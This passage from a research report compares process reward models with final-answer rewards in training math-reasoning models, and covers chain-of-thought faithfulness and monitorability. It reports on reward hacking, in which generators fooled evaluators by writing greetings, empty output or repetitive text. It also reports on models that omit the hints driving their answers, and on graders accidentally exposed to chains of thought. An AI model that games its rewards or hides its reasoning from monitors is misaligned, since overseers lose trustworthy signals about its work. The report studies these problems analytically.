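A small temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, line 4 of the fraction solution gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

To test this, Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three generators on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared three rewards: final answers only, PRM scores only, and PRM scores plus final-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

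| Generator | Before | Answers only | PRM only | PRM, plus a tenth of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

PRM scores alone did about as well as final answers alone, and the runs that used a PRM needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. Combining the two did best on all three generators. The largest lead was 5.0 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 4.5 of those points come from nine more correct answers on AMC23, a 40-question test where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The leads of 2.7 and 3.8 points for the other two generators are more convincing because they are spread over several benchmarks.

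The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the PRM-only run, the PRM's scores kept rising after update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every PRM-only experiment and consider it inevitable with this kind of PRM. Their table reports the best saved version of each generator, so it doesn't show the damage. They noticed the hacking begin only because they logged final-answer accuracy, which the PRM-only training did not use. Someone training on unsolved problems would see only the rising scores.

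### How generators fooled the PRM

The late failure came at update 270, when the generator stopped solving problems and wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows. A greeting contains no mathematical error, and the PRM gave it a high score. Any evaluator that checks only for mistakes may have this weakness, since a generator can avoid mistakes most easily by making no claims.

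A different baseline led to the opposite problem. It penalised solutions with many steps, so the generator learned to write everything as one step, and the PRM could no longer judge the reasoning line by line.

Final-answer rewards did not prevent every failure either. In one run with both kinds of reward, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. At update 361, the generator began writing long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. The PRM didn't penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing similar. Cheng and colleagues then tried giving repetitive solutions a reward of 0, but the generator produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

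### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

A PRM could also measure something that padding doesn't increase. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer:

A^μ(step) = Q^μ(after the step) − Q^μ(before the step),

where Q^μ is the share of attempts in which a generator called μ finishes the partial solution correctly. Restating the question leaves this chance where it was, so it earns nothing, and ten trivial steps together also earn about nothing. If the estimates are exact, the progress made by all the steps of a solution can't add up to more than 1.

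This is the advantage that Jia and colleagues analysed, but with an important change. If μ is the generator in training, rewarding its advantages gives exactly the same update as the outcome reward alone, because the standard algorithm already computes them. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different generator, which they call the prover. The effective reward for a step is

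Q^π(after the step) + α · A^μ(step),

where π is the generator in training and α sets the size of the bonus for progress.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak one fails from everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from everywhere, so both report almost no progress for any step. One way to build a prover of intermediate strength is to give the generator K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. Suppose the generator succeeds 5% of the time after one candidate step and 15% of the time after another:

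| Attempts allowed | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| 4 | 19% | 48% | 29 points |
| 32 | 81% | 99% | 19 points |
| 128 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 0.1 points |

Four attempts separate the steps best in this example. Setlur and colleagues also found that four worked best when they used progress scores to guide a search. Their theory gives a lower bound on how much the generator improves with each update. The bound is higher when the prover's scores vary more across the generator's possible steps, and lower if the prover and the generator disagree too much about which steps are good.

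A prover can therefore be weaker than the generator it helps to train. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a model with 2 billion parameters was the best prover for generators with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, even though both generators soon became stronger than it. The answer key determines what counts as success, and the prover supplies only its chances of success, so this differs from having a weaker model judge a stronger one.

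Setlur and colleagues say that earlier PRMs trained on automatic labels had beaten outcome rewards by only 1–2%. In their experiments, adding the progress bonus improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone (the abstract says more than 6%) and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The generators also produced more varied solutions and, when combined with search, solved problems that the original model had not solved in 256 attempts. An outcome reward penalises every step of a failed solution equally, while the progress bonus still reinforces a promising opening, so the generator has more chances to build on it.

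Training failed badly when the reward was the prover's chance of success after a step instead of the change in that chance. With strong provers, the trained generators only rephrased the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a rephrased question, so rephrasing received nearly the full reward every time. Cheng and colleagues' runs had a similar "only thinking, not solving" failure, although the two evaluators measured different things.

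This method uses known answers both to count the prover's successes and to compute the outcome part of the reward. A trained evaluator could estimate progress on a new problem without a known answer, but these experiments do not test whether the estimates would stay accurate during training without the outcome reward.

### Updating the evaluator during training

Another remedy is to retrain the evaluator as the generator changes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, which introduces a method called PRIME. Their evaluator is itself a language model, π_φ, and they compare it with a frozen reference model, π_ref. The reward for token y_t of a solution to problem x is

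r_t = β · log [ π_φ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

where y_<t is the solution so far and β is a constant. If the evaluator gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the reward is β log 2, or about 0.69β.

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so these rewards add up to the same log ratio for the whole solution. PRIME trains that total to predict whether the final answer is right, as an ORM is trained. This training produces a reward for each token without any step labels, so the evaluator can be used like a PRM.

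After each batch, the generator's newest solutions and the results of their answer checks become training data for the evaluator. If the generator produces a kind of wrong solution that the evaluator overrates, the next round of training lowers the score for such solutions. This correction misses false positives, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. It also requires a known answer for every training problem, and Cheng and colleagues object that PRIME still relies heavily on these answers for its training signal.

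On the five benchmarks in the PURE study, the published PRIME model averaged 48.9. The study's own models, trained from the same base model, averaged 48.3 when rewarded only for final answers and 49.3 when rewarded only with PRM scores. The training recipes differed, so scores this close don't show which method is better.

### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

The best-known negative verdict comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), their report on an influential reasoning model, Guo, Yang and colleagues list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons:

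- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't produce enough labels for large-scale training.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

They still considered PRMs useful for re-ranking and guided search, but concluded that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefits were small compared with the extra computation. They published no measurements to support this, so it is best read as an engineering judgement by a team with unusual experience of training at scale. The PURE results support the third reason, but they also weaken the case for giving up on PRMs altogether, because a small share of known answers kept the hacking under control.

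Final-answer rewards became common partly for practical reasons. Answers can be checked automatically across huge numbers of attempts, and the same approach extends to generated code, which a program can test. Yang and colleagues point out that GRPO also avoids training a value network, a second model, often about as large as the generator, that older algorithms use to estimate baselines. Adding a PRM means running a second model again.

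These rewards depend on having an answer that a program can recognise. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, note that such answers can be hard to obtain and check, which largely restricts the method to easily checked mathematics and code. Even when the answer is known, a program can fail to recognise a correct response. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested automatic checkers on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to compare. One common checker recognised only 10.1% of the right answers, and the best recognised 68.4%. A learned reward model with a lenient threshold recognised 91.7% but also accepted 46.4% of the wrong answers.

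### Combining learned scores with an answer check

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, combines a reliable answer check with a learned reward model that makes finer distinctions. Their reward model scores whole solutions, and they leave step scores to future work, but HERO's way of combining the two signals could also work for a PRM.

The answer checker first sorts the solutions to a problem into right and wrong. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores within each group, to a range from −α to α for wrong solutions and from 1 − β to 1 + β for right ones. If α and β are both 0.05, the highest-scored wrong solution gets 0.05 and the lowest-scored right one gets 0.95, so every wrong solution gets a lower reward than every right one. When all the solutions are wrong, their rewards still differ, so the generator can still learn from them. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the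 reward model's scores vary widely.

The safeguard is weaker when every solution is wrong. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it would scale up rewards that span a range of only 0.1 into advantages of normal size. The learned scores would then determine the whole update, however small α is.

Tao and colleagues compared HERO with each of its two components alone, the answer check and the reward model. With Qwen3-4B-Base trained on problems with easily checked answers, HERO averaged 62.0 on four benchmarks of that kind, compared with 58.3 for the answer check and 56.4 for the reward model. On two "hard-to-verify" benchmarks, HERO scored 66.3, the answer check 57.1 and the reward model 54.6. These benchmarks are hard to verify because of the format of their answers, but they still have reference answers, which GPT-4o used for grading. With a weaker generator,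 HERO's gains over the answer check were smaller, at 2.5 and 2.3 points respectively. Ranking the wrong solutions mattered more than ranking the right ones, which fits the idea that answer checks are least informative when the generator fails.

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, uses step scores only when every solution in a group is wrong. It then gives each step the sum of its own PRM score and those of all later steps, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains both right and wrong solutions, VeriGate applies ordinary GRPO.

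The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects a bias and uses no PRM.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Final answers, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Final answers, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of PRM scores | 10.0 |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step rewards, used on every problem | 21.7 |
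| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to groups with no right answer made the biggest difference. It raised the crude product score from 10.0 to 26.7, and without it VeriGate's own step rewards did worse than plain GRPO. VeriGate beat plain GRPO by 3.0 points but Dr. GRPO by only 1.2. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, VeriGate averaged 43.6, compared with 42.0 for plain GRPO.

Agrawal and colleagues report average gains of about 20% and 12% for the two generators. They averaged the relative gains across benchmarks, which gives great weight to small tests with low scores. For example, the larger generator's accuracy on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, a relative gain of 50% from one more correct answer.

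There are two reasons to doubt that VeriGate has solved reward hacking. First, it still adds up future step scores, so within an all-wrong group a long run of acceptable steps can get a higher total reward than a short one. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if all the summed rewards for a problem rise by the same amount or by the same factor, but padding one solution raises only that solution's rewards. Second, VeriGate falls back on the PRM for problems that the generator always fails, which are likely to be the hardest ones, where the PRM is least trustworthy. Agrawal and colleagues found that the PRM's scores match correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions get low scores.

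They also checked for reward hacking by scoring the trained generators' solutions with a second PRM, from Math-Shepherd. Solutions from the generator trained on the product of PRM scores averaged 0.51 on the PRM used in training and 0.03 on the second. VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The first generator had clearly learned to score well on one particular PRM. But only 1.7% of its final answers were right, compared with 1.6% for VeriGate, so VeriGate's higher score on the second PRM is weak evidence that it reasons better.

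A PRM can also help training without supplying a reward. In *Recycling Failures*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that simply adding step scores to final-answer training is ineffective. Their method, SCOPE, uses a PRM to find the first doubtful step in a failed solution. It keeps the steps before that point and has a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write the rest. The generator then learns from the repaired solution. It can't raise its reward by producing steps that the PRM scores highly, because the PRM only determines where the repair begins. Ren and colleagues report solutions 13.5% more diverse than with GRPO. However, SCOPE needs a known answer to identify failures and a stronger model to repair them, so it offers little help on problems that the strongest model can't solve.

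### When step rewards have beaten final-answer rewards

Learned step scores have beaten final-answer rewards mainly when known answers limited the harm the scores could do. The table gives the gains over training on final-answer rewards alone.

| Method | Job of the learned scores | Gain | Where known answers enter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PURE, PRM only | The whole reward | −0.3 to +1.8 points | Labelling the PRM's data and noticing hacking |
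| PURE, plus a tenth of the answers | Most of the reward | +2.7 to +5.0 points | The same, and rewards on a tenth of the problems |
| Setlur and colleagues | A bonus for progress | More than 6% or 7% | Measuring progress and rewarding outcomes |
| VeriGate | A fallback when every answer is wrong | +1.6 to +3.0 points over GRPO | Deciding when to use the PRM |
| HERO (scores for whole solutions) | Ranking within the right and wrong groups | +2.5 to +3.7 points on easily checked answers | Sorting solutions into right and wrong |

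The gains are most plausible on problems that the generator usually fails, where a final-answer reward seldom distinguishes one attempt from another. The PRM must still score those failed attempts accurately, which limits how hard the problems can be. The return must also be defined so that padding a solution doesn't raise it, or an answer check must override the step scores often enough to keep padding from taking over. Step labels have added less where the answer reward was already informative. In Uesato and colleagues' grade-school math experiments, training against a PRM did no better than training against an ORM. All the generators in the table have 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the comparisons don't show whether the gains would hold at the scale where DeepSeek gave up on PRMs.

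Most of these methods can't run as designed on a problem that nobody has solved. Without a known answer, VeriGate could not check whether all its attempts had failed, HERO could not sort its solutions, and PRIME could not correct its evaluator. The answer-free version of PURE could run, but its gains over final-answer training were small and uneven, and training eventually led to reward hacking every time. Its training problems also came from MATH, the same source as the PRM's labels. The version that used answers for a tenth of the problems is more promising, because it learned mostly from problems without an answer. However, that tenth was a random sample of the same problems. If the target problems were unsolved, the available answers would come from easier ones, and the generator might reason correctly on problems with answers while learning to exploit the PRM's errors on the rest. Sun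 and colleagues came closer to this situation in experiments described later in this report. They trained the evaluator only on easy problems and then used it to train a generator on hard ones.

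## Do the graded steps show how the model reached its answer?

A PRM scores the steps a generator writes, but those steps may not record how the generator found its answer. For example, the answer to the fraction problem from the start of this report is 14. If that problem was in the generator's training data, the generator might recall the 14 first and then write five correct lines of algebra that lead to it. A good PRM should score every line near 1 because every line is valid, even though the lines don't show how the generator got 14.

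An accurate record of how the model reached its answer can also get low grades. Suppose the generator tries numerators in turn and writes down each attempt: 10 gives 10/23, 12 gives 12/29, and 14 gives 14/35, which equals 2/5. A labeller looking for steps that make progress might mark down most of this trial and error.

A PRM may be grading either a finished argument or working text, which is what a model writes before it commits to an answer. A finished argument, like a proof in a textbook, is valid or invalid regardless of how anyone found it. People read working text as evidence about the model's reasoning, and researchers call it faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

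### What each argument for PRMs requires

The accuracy argument depends only on the written solutions, not on whether they show how the model reached its answers. If Lightman and colleagues' generator had recalled half of its answers instead of working them out, the PRM's choices among its solutions would have been just as correct. Catching false positives doesn't require faithfulness either, because a step like "There are 2 days in a day" is wrong however the model reached its answer.

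The safety argument for process supervision depends on the written steps determining the model's answer. Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", and they expected it to encourage models to follow a process that people endorse. But the reward applies only to the written steps, so if something else determines the answer, training makes endorsed steps more common without supervising what produces the answer.

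When the steps are actions, part of the safety argument holds even if the model's written reasoning is unfaithful. In Uesato and colleagues' example of the manipulative assistant, rating each action removes the extra reward for manipulation, whatever the assistant writes to itself beforehand. A line of mathematics, however, affects nobody until someone relies on it, so its value for safety depends on what it shows about the model.

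The generator that Lightman and colleagues used in 2023 wrote a single solution that was both its working and its finished argument, so there was less reason to separate the two. They had fine-tuned it on model-written solutions with correct answers, but this was only to make it put each step on a new line. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write long "thinking" first and then a separate answer for the user, so developers now have to decide which of the two a PRM should score.

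### Testing whether working text is faithful

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its text mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention what had driven their answers. For some types of hint, their working text acknowledged the hint in as few as 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer.

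*Why Models Know But Don't Say* also reports results for open-weight reasoning models, whose thinking anyone can read. In a keyword count, 87.5% of the thinking texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. If both percentages cover the same responses, the thinking acknowledged the hint and the answer left it out in at least 58.9% of cases. The 87.5% doesn't contradict Anthropic's lower figure of 25%, which is for particular hints on other models. A keyword count is also a lenient measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a cue only at the end, when it compares its answer with the hint, even though the cue played no part in its reasoning.

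That paper's main objection is instead that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. Someone who glimpses "14" in the margin and then works through the algebra may give a truthful but incomplete account that describes the algebra and omits the glimpse. The paper tested small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that were not trained to reason at length, so its results don't show how often this explains omissions by reasoning models.

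An omission is a problem for the safety argument even if everything the model writes is true, because a PRM can only score written steps. If the hint is wrong, the model has to write at least one bad step to reach the hinted answer, and a PRM may catch that step without knowing about the hint. But if the hint is right, every step can be valid, and the PRM has nothing to mark down.

Other tests change the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. In the fraction problem, a researcher could replace the fourth line with "5x = 6x − 7" and let the model continue. If it then answers 7, the text is clearly guiding the answer. If it still answers 14, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have noticed the mistake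 and corrected it.

A third method examines the model's internal activations. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study of "reasoning theater", which used them to show that models sometimes settle on an answer early and keep writing reasoning. The lines written after that point may all be valid, and a PRM would score them as highly as lines the model needed to reach its answer.

Working text still has some value. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the comparison tested only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Faithfulness seems to vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single percentage for all reasoning models would mean little.

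We can plausibly expect some faithfulness on hard problems, because a model that can't multiply two long numbers without writing has to write down the intermediate results and use them to reach the answer. This reason weakens as models get better at reasoning without writing. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied that ability at OpenAI, along with how far models can control what they write in their chains of thought. Better base models and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. They conclude that chains of thought will become harder to use for monitoring as models scale, though they call both measures imperfect proxies.

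### Why OpenAI keeps graders away from the chain of thought

Developers now use models' written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that someone can block the response or examine it further. Developers want to preserve monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this intention out.

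*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the documentation that the company thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. One of the practices, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, is that automated graders should not be given a model's step-by-step reasoning. Rewarding a model for how its written steps look can make them less informative about the reasoning behind them.

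OpenAI's 2026 guideline is in tension with its 2023 claim that rewarding an endorsed chain of thought is inherently safer. The 2023 researchers treated the text as if it were the reasoning, and rewarded it to make the reasoning better. Under the 2026 guideline, the text is evidence of the reasoning and is useful only while it stays informative. The guideline does not contradict the claim that step scores find errors or improve the choice of answers.

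OpenAI's guideline would rule out applying PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, to a reasoning model's thinking, because PURE rewards every line the generator writes. It would still allow re-ranking solutions with a PRM, which puts no training pressure on the generator unless developers later fine-tune the generator on the solutions the PRM picked.

Developers have found this separation hard to maintain. OpenAI discovered that graders had read chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. It found no clear damage to monitorability, and *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with its analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains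 of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected two other models.

OpenAI's finding is mildly reassuring about graders that see some of a model's working text by mistake, but it is weak evidence about PRMs. A PRM that scored every line of that text throughout training would probably apply much more pressure.

Even when the working text isn't graded, training still changes it, because a reward for the final answer affects every token that led to it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the frontier scale of the time did not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. In later work, Pachocki and colleagues are more pessimistic because they consider the effects of further scaling. The two findings are compatible,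 but the earlier one doesn't show that larger models will remain easy to monitor.

### Grading only the finished argument

Supporters of PRMs can reply that the generator can reason in text that no grader sees and then write out a solution, with the PRM scoring only the solution. This keeps much of the appeal of PRMs, because the scores still locate errors in the solution, can expose a right answer reached by a bad argument, and favour explanations that a reader can follow. The evidence on accuracy mostly still applies, because Lightman and colleagues' PRM also scored complete written solutions.

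It is also sensible to have the PRM score the argument and a separate monitor read the thinking without affecting the reward. If the monitor finds a problem, developers have to respond without penalising the text. The Indian Express lists practices including cleaning the training data, penalising attempts to exploit the test environment, and automatically pausing a run when live monitoring detects a harmful action.

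Grading only the written solution makes the training signal less precise. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of thinking and then a 500-token solution. The PRM can identify a faulty line in the solution, but not which part of the thinking produced the fault. All 10,000 thinking tokens get the same credit or blame, as they would with a final-answer reward. The argument that step grades provide more information than a final-answer reward therefore applies to less than 5% of the text, and not to the thinking, where the model searched for the answer.

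Developers also can no longer claim to supervise how the model reasons. In the hint experiments, models disclosed the hint much less often in their answers than in their thinking, so a grader that sees only answers has the less revealing text. OpenAI likewise found that monitors do far worse when they see only actions and outputs than when they can read the chain of thought. A monitor can make up for some of this if the thinking stays informative.

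Keeping the working text informative may take extra computation. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computation to run, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". Lightman and colleagues' claim that process supervision has a *negative* alignment tax is much weaker if the gain in accuracy comes from grading finished arguments, while the safety depends on ungraded working text that takes extra computation to keep readable.

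Whether the graded steps show how the model reached its answer matters more for forecasts and policy recommendations than for mathematical proofs. A valid proof settles a mathematical question, and nobody can write a valid proof of the opposite conclusion, so it makes little difference whether the model started from a hint. But a capable model can write a plausible case for either side of a forecast or policy question without including a step that a grader would reject. A reader then can't tell from the finished argument whether the model chose its conclusion to please the user.

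## Can an evaluator trained on easy problems judge hard ones?

Sun and colleagues trained evaluators only on the easier problems in MATH and then used them on the harder ones. The evaluators helped to choose among a generator's solutions to hard problems, but they helped much less, and possibly not at all, in training a generator to solve such problems. Benchmarks built from olympiad problems suggest that the ability to find errors only partly carries over to harder mathematics.

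### The easy-to-hard experiment

MATH contains 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Sun and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Training could use the question, a worked solution and the answer for each easy problem, but only the question for each hard one, as if nobody had solved it. They tested on the same 500 problems as OpenAI, set aside another 500 for validation, and trained on the rest.

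Their base models were Llemma 7B and Llemma 34B, open models with 7 and 34 billion parameters and extra pretraining on mathematics. From these they made both generators and evaluators, using two collections of training data:

- Human step labels came from PRM800K. The demonstrations in this version were correct solutions from the same dataset, which a version of GPT-4 had written.
- Automatic step labels came from Math-Shepherd's rollouts. ChatGPT had written the demonstrations, which belong to a dataset called MetaMath and include grade-school problems.

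So stronger models wrote the "human" demonstrations in both versions, as the paper acknowledges by calling them simulated.

They trained an ORM, a PRM, and the combined evaluator from the hallway example, which judges each step as a PRM does and then, at the final answer, judges the whole solution as an ORM does.

### Choosing among solutions to hard problems

Re-ranking 1,024 solutions per problem from the 34B generator, using an evaluator trained only on easy problems, solved 52.5% of the test problems, the best result in the study. A majority vote among 256 solutions from the same generator solved 46.0%, and a majority vote for a generator fine-tuned on all five levels solved 46.4%. The difference in the number of solutions probably doesn't explain the gap, because majority voting gained only about 1.3 points with each doubling from 16 to 256 solutions. Two more doublings at that rate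 would bring it to 48.6%.

The 52.5% figure covers both easy and hard problems. Sun and colleagues report that weighted voting beat majority voting by a larger margin on the hard problems, which is their main evidence that evaluators generalise from easy to hard better than generators do. A 34B evaluator greatly improved the 7B generator's results, and a 7B evaluator still improved the 34B generator's results.

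One of their examples suggests why this works. A level 4 problem asks how many sides a regular polygon has if each interior angle is 6.5 times each exterior angle. The correct answer is 15, which 94 of the generator's solutions gave, but 132 gave 0. In one of these 132, the generator misused the formula for the sum of the angles, reached the equation 6.5 = 180, and concluded that no such polygon exists. The evaluator's scores for the solutions answering 0 totaled 0.03, compared with 17.3 for those answering 15.

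A competition problem can be hard because it takes many steps or because the right approach is difficult to think of, even when each line is ordinary algebra. The evaluator doesn't have to think of the approach, and mistakes such as misusing an angle formula also occur on easier problems. Training on easy problems may therefore be enough to judge the lines.

The results by subject are consistent with this explanation. The combined evaluator generalised best on algebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, and worst on counting and probability. A reader can often check a line of algebra against the one before it, but a line in a counting problem can look sensible and still omit half the cases, as in the earlier problem about two bags of coloured balls.

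### Training the generator against the evaluator

Sun and colleagues then used their PRMs as rewards in reinforcement learning, with 7B models throughout. They tried two main algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the generator on its own fresh solutions. Iterative DPO (direct preference optimization) takes a better and a worse solution to the same problem, trains the generator to make the better one more likely, and repeats with new solutions.

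The paper's best generator solved 170 of the 500 test problems (34.0%) with one attempt each. The paper compares this with 165 (33.0%) for the previous best result from reinforcement learning, which had used problems of every level.

The paper also gives separate percentages for easy and hard problems. These imply that the test set has 238 easy and 262 hard problems, so we can calculate how many of each the generators solved. Every generator in the table had first learned to imitate solutions to easy problems.

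| Further training | Human labels: easy solved | Human labels: hard solved | Automatic labels: easy solved | Automatic labels: hard solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67 | 32 | 105 | 39 |
| PPO on easy problems, with answers | 100 | 37 | 121 | 40 |
| PPO on all problems, with answers to all | 100 | 28 | 121 | 35 |
| PPO on all problems, with the PRM and answers to easy ones | 108 | 39 | 128 | 42 |
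| DPO on easy problems, with the PRM and answers | 100 | 32 | 128 | 42 |
| DPO on all problems, with the PRM and answers to easy ones | – | – | 118 | 28 |
| DPO on all problems, with the PRM and answers to all | 91 | 30 | 114 | 32 |

Most of the improvement is on easy problems. With human labels, PPO with the PRM solved 48 more problems than imitation alone, 41 easy and 7 hard. PPO without an evaluator, using only answers to easy problems, gained 5 of those 7. With automatic labels, PPO with the PRM solved 23 more easy problems and 3 more hard ones.

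The version with the PRM therefore solved only two more hard problems than the version without it, under either kind of label. For a generator that solves about 40 of 262 problems, the random choice of test problems alone produces a standard deviation of nearly 6, so a difference of two is well within chance variation.

The PPO runs also can't show where those two problems came from, because they added the PRM and the hard questions together, and none used the PRM on easy questions alone. DPO does have such a run, and it makes the case for hard questions look weaker. With automatic labels, DPO on easy questions alone solved 42 hard problems, and adding hard questions scored by the PRM cut this to 28. The run on easy questions also solved 170 problems in total, which equalled the study's best reinforcement learning result without using any hard questions in that stage of training.

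It isn't clear why DPO did poorly when the researchers added hard questions. According to the paper, the program formed a training pair only if two solutions' scores differed by more than 1. The PRM contributes a score between 0 and 1, and the answer check adds 0 or 1. Without an answer to check against, two solutions' scores can't differ by more than 1, so hard questions should have produced no pairs. The PRM may not have caused the poor result, because DPO also did badly when it had the true answers to the hard problems.

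One comparison favours the evaluator. In PPO training on all the problems, replacing the answers to hard ones with PRM scores raised the number of hard problems solved from 28 to 39 with human labels and from 35 to 42 with automatic ones. This may be because answer checks give a weak generator little information about hard problems, where nearly all its attempts fail. But the PRM also scored the easy problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the answers to hard ones. Oddly, training with true answers to hard problems also left the generator worse at hard problems than training on easy ones alone, so these runs evidently had some problem besides a shortage of answers.

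Sun and colleagues also relied on some answers to hard problems, because they chose which version of each generator to keep by its accuracy on the 500 validation problems, which come from all five levels. Reward hacking ruined the generator in the PURE experiments, and researchers who have such answers can stop training before that happens. Someone working on unsolved problems would not have them.

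### Other explanations for the transfer

The re-ranking result is more convincing than the reinforcement learning result, but step labels may not explain it. ORMs trained on easy problems did about as well at re-ranking as PRMs, which were only slightly ahead on hard problems. In one DPO comparison, the ORM version reached 29.2% and the PRM version 30.4%. In another, they reached 31.2% and 34.0%. Sun and colleagues call these results similar, though the second gap is 14 test problems.

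They think the ORM had learned to judge steps, as Uesato and colleagues found on grade-school problems. On MATH too, the ORM's predictions agreed more with the PRM's than with the final-answer labels the ORM was trained on. An evaluator may therefore learn to recognise bad steps from either step labels or final-answer labels, and still recognise them in harder problems.

The combined evaluator was better at re-ranking only when people had labeled the steps. Adding outcome labels to Math-Shepherd's rollout labels did not significantly improve the results, probably because those labels already come from final answers.

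Another difficulty is that withholding the hard solutions cost the generator almost nothing. The 7B generators solved the following numbers of the 262 hard problems after imitation alone:

| Solutions imitated | From PRM800K | From MetaMath |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All levels | 26 | 36 |
| Easy only | 32 | 39 |
| Hard only | 34 | 40 |

On hard problems, a generator fine-tuned on solutions at every level did no better than one fine-tuned only on easy solutions. It is therefore a weak baseline for a generator that beats it with help from an evaluator trained on easy problems. Solutions to hard problems may help larger models more. For the 34B generator with MetaMath data, fine-tuning on all levels scored 3.2 points higher than fine-tuning on easy problems across the whole test set, but the paper gives no separate figure for hard problems.

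Pretraining also makes the result harder to interpret. Only the later training was restricted to easy problems, and Llemma had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, probably including material at the level of hard competition problems. Labels on easy problems may have taught it to apply knowledge it already had. That would still be useful, since many unsolved problems use known mathematics. But the result gives little reason to expect the same success on a problem that needs ideas absent from the pretraining text.

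The gap in difficulty was also small, since level 4 is right above level 3. I'd find the result more persuasive if an evaluator trained on level 1 alone had done well on level 5.

### The same test on programming problems

Sun and colleagues repeated the re-ranking experiment on APPS, a dataset of programming problems, using 100 introductory problems, 300 from job interviews and 100 from competitions. They fine-tuned Code Llama models on introductory problems only and trained an ORM on solutions to the same kind of problem. They did not test a PRM.

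With one attempt per problem, the 34B generator wrote programs that passed every test for 18 of the interview problems and 1 of the competition problems. When the ORM chose among 16 programs, these counts rose to 32 and 3. A perfect selector would have reached 55 and 8. For the 7B generator, the ORM raised the counts from 9 and 0 to 15 and 3.

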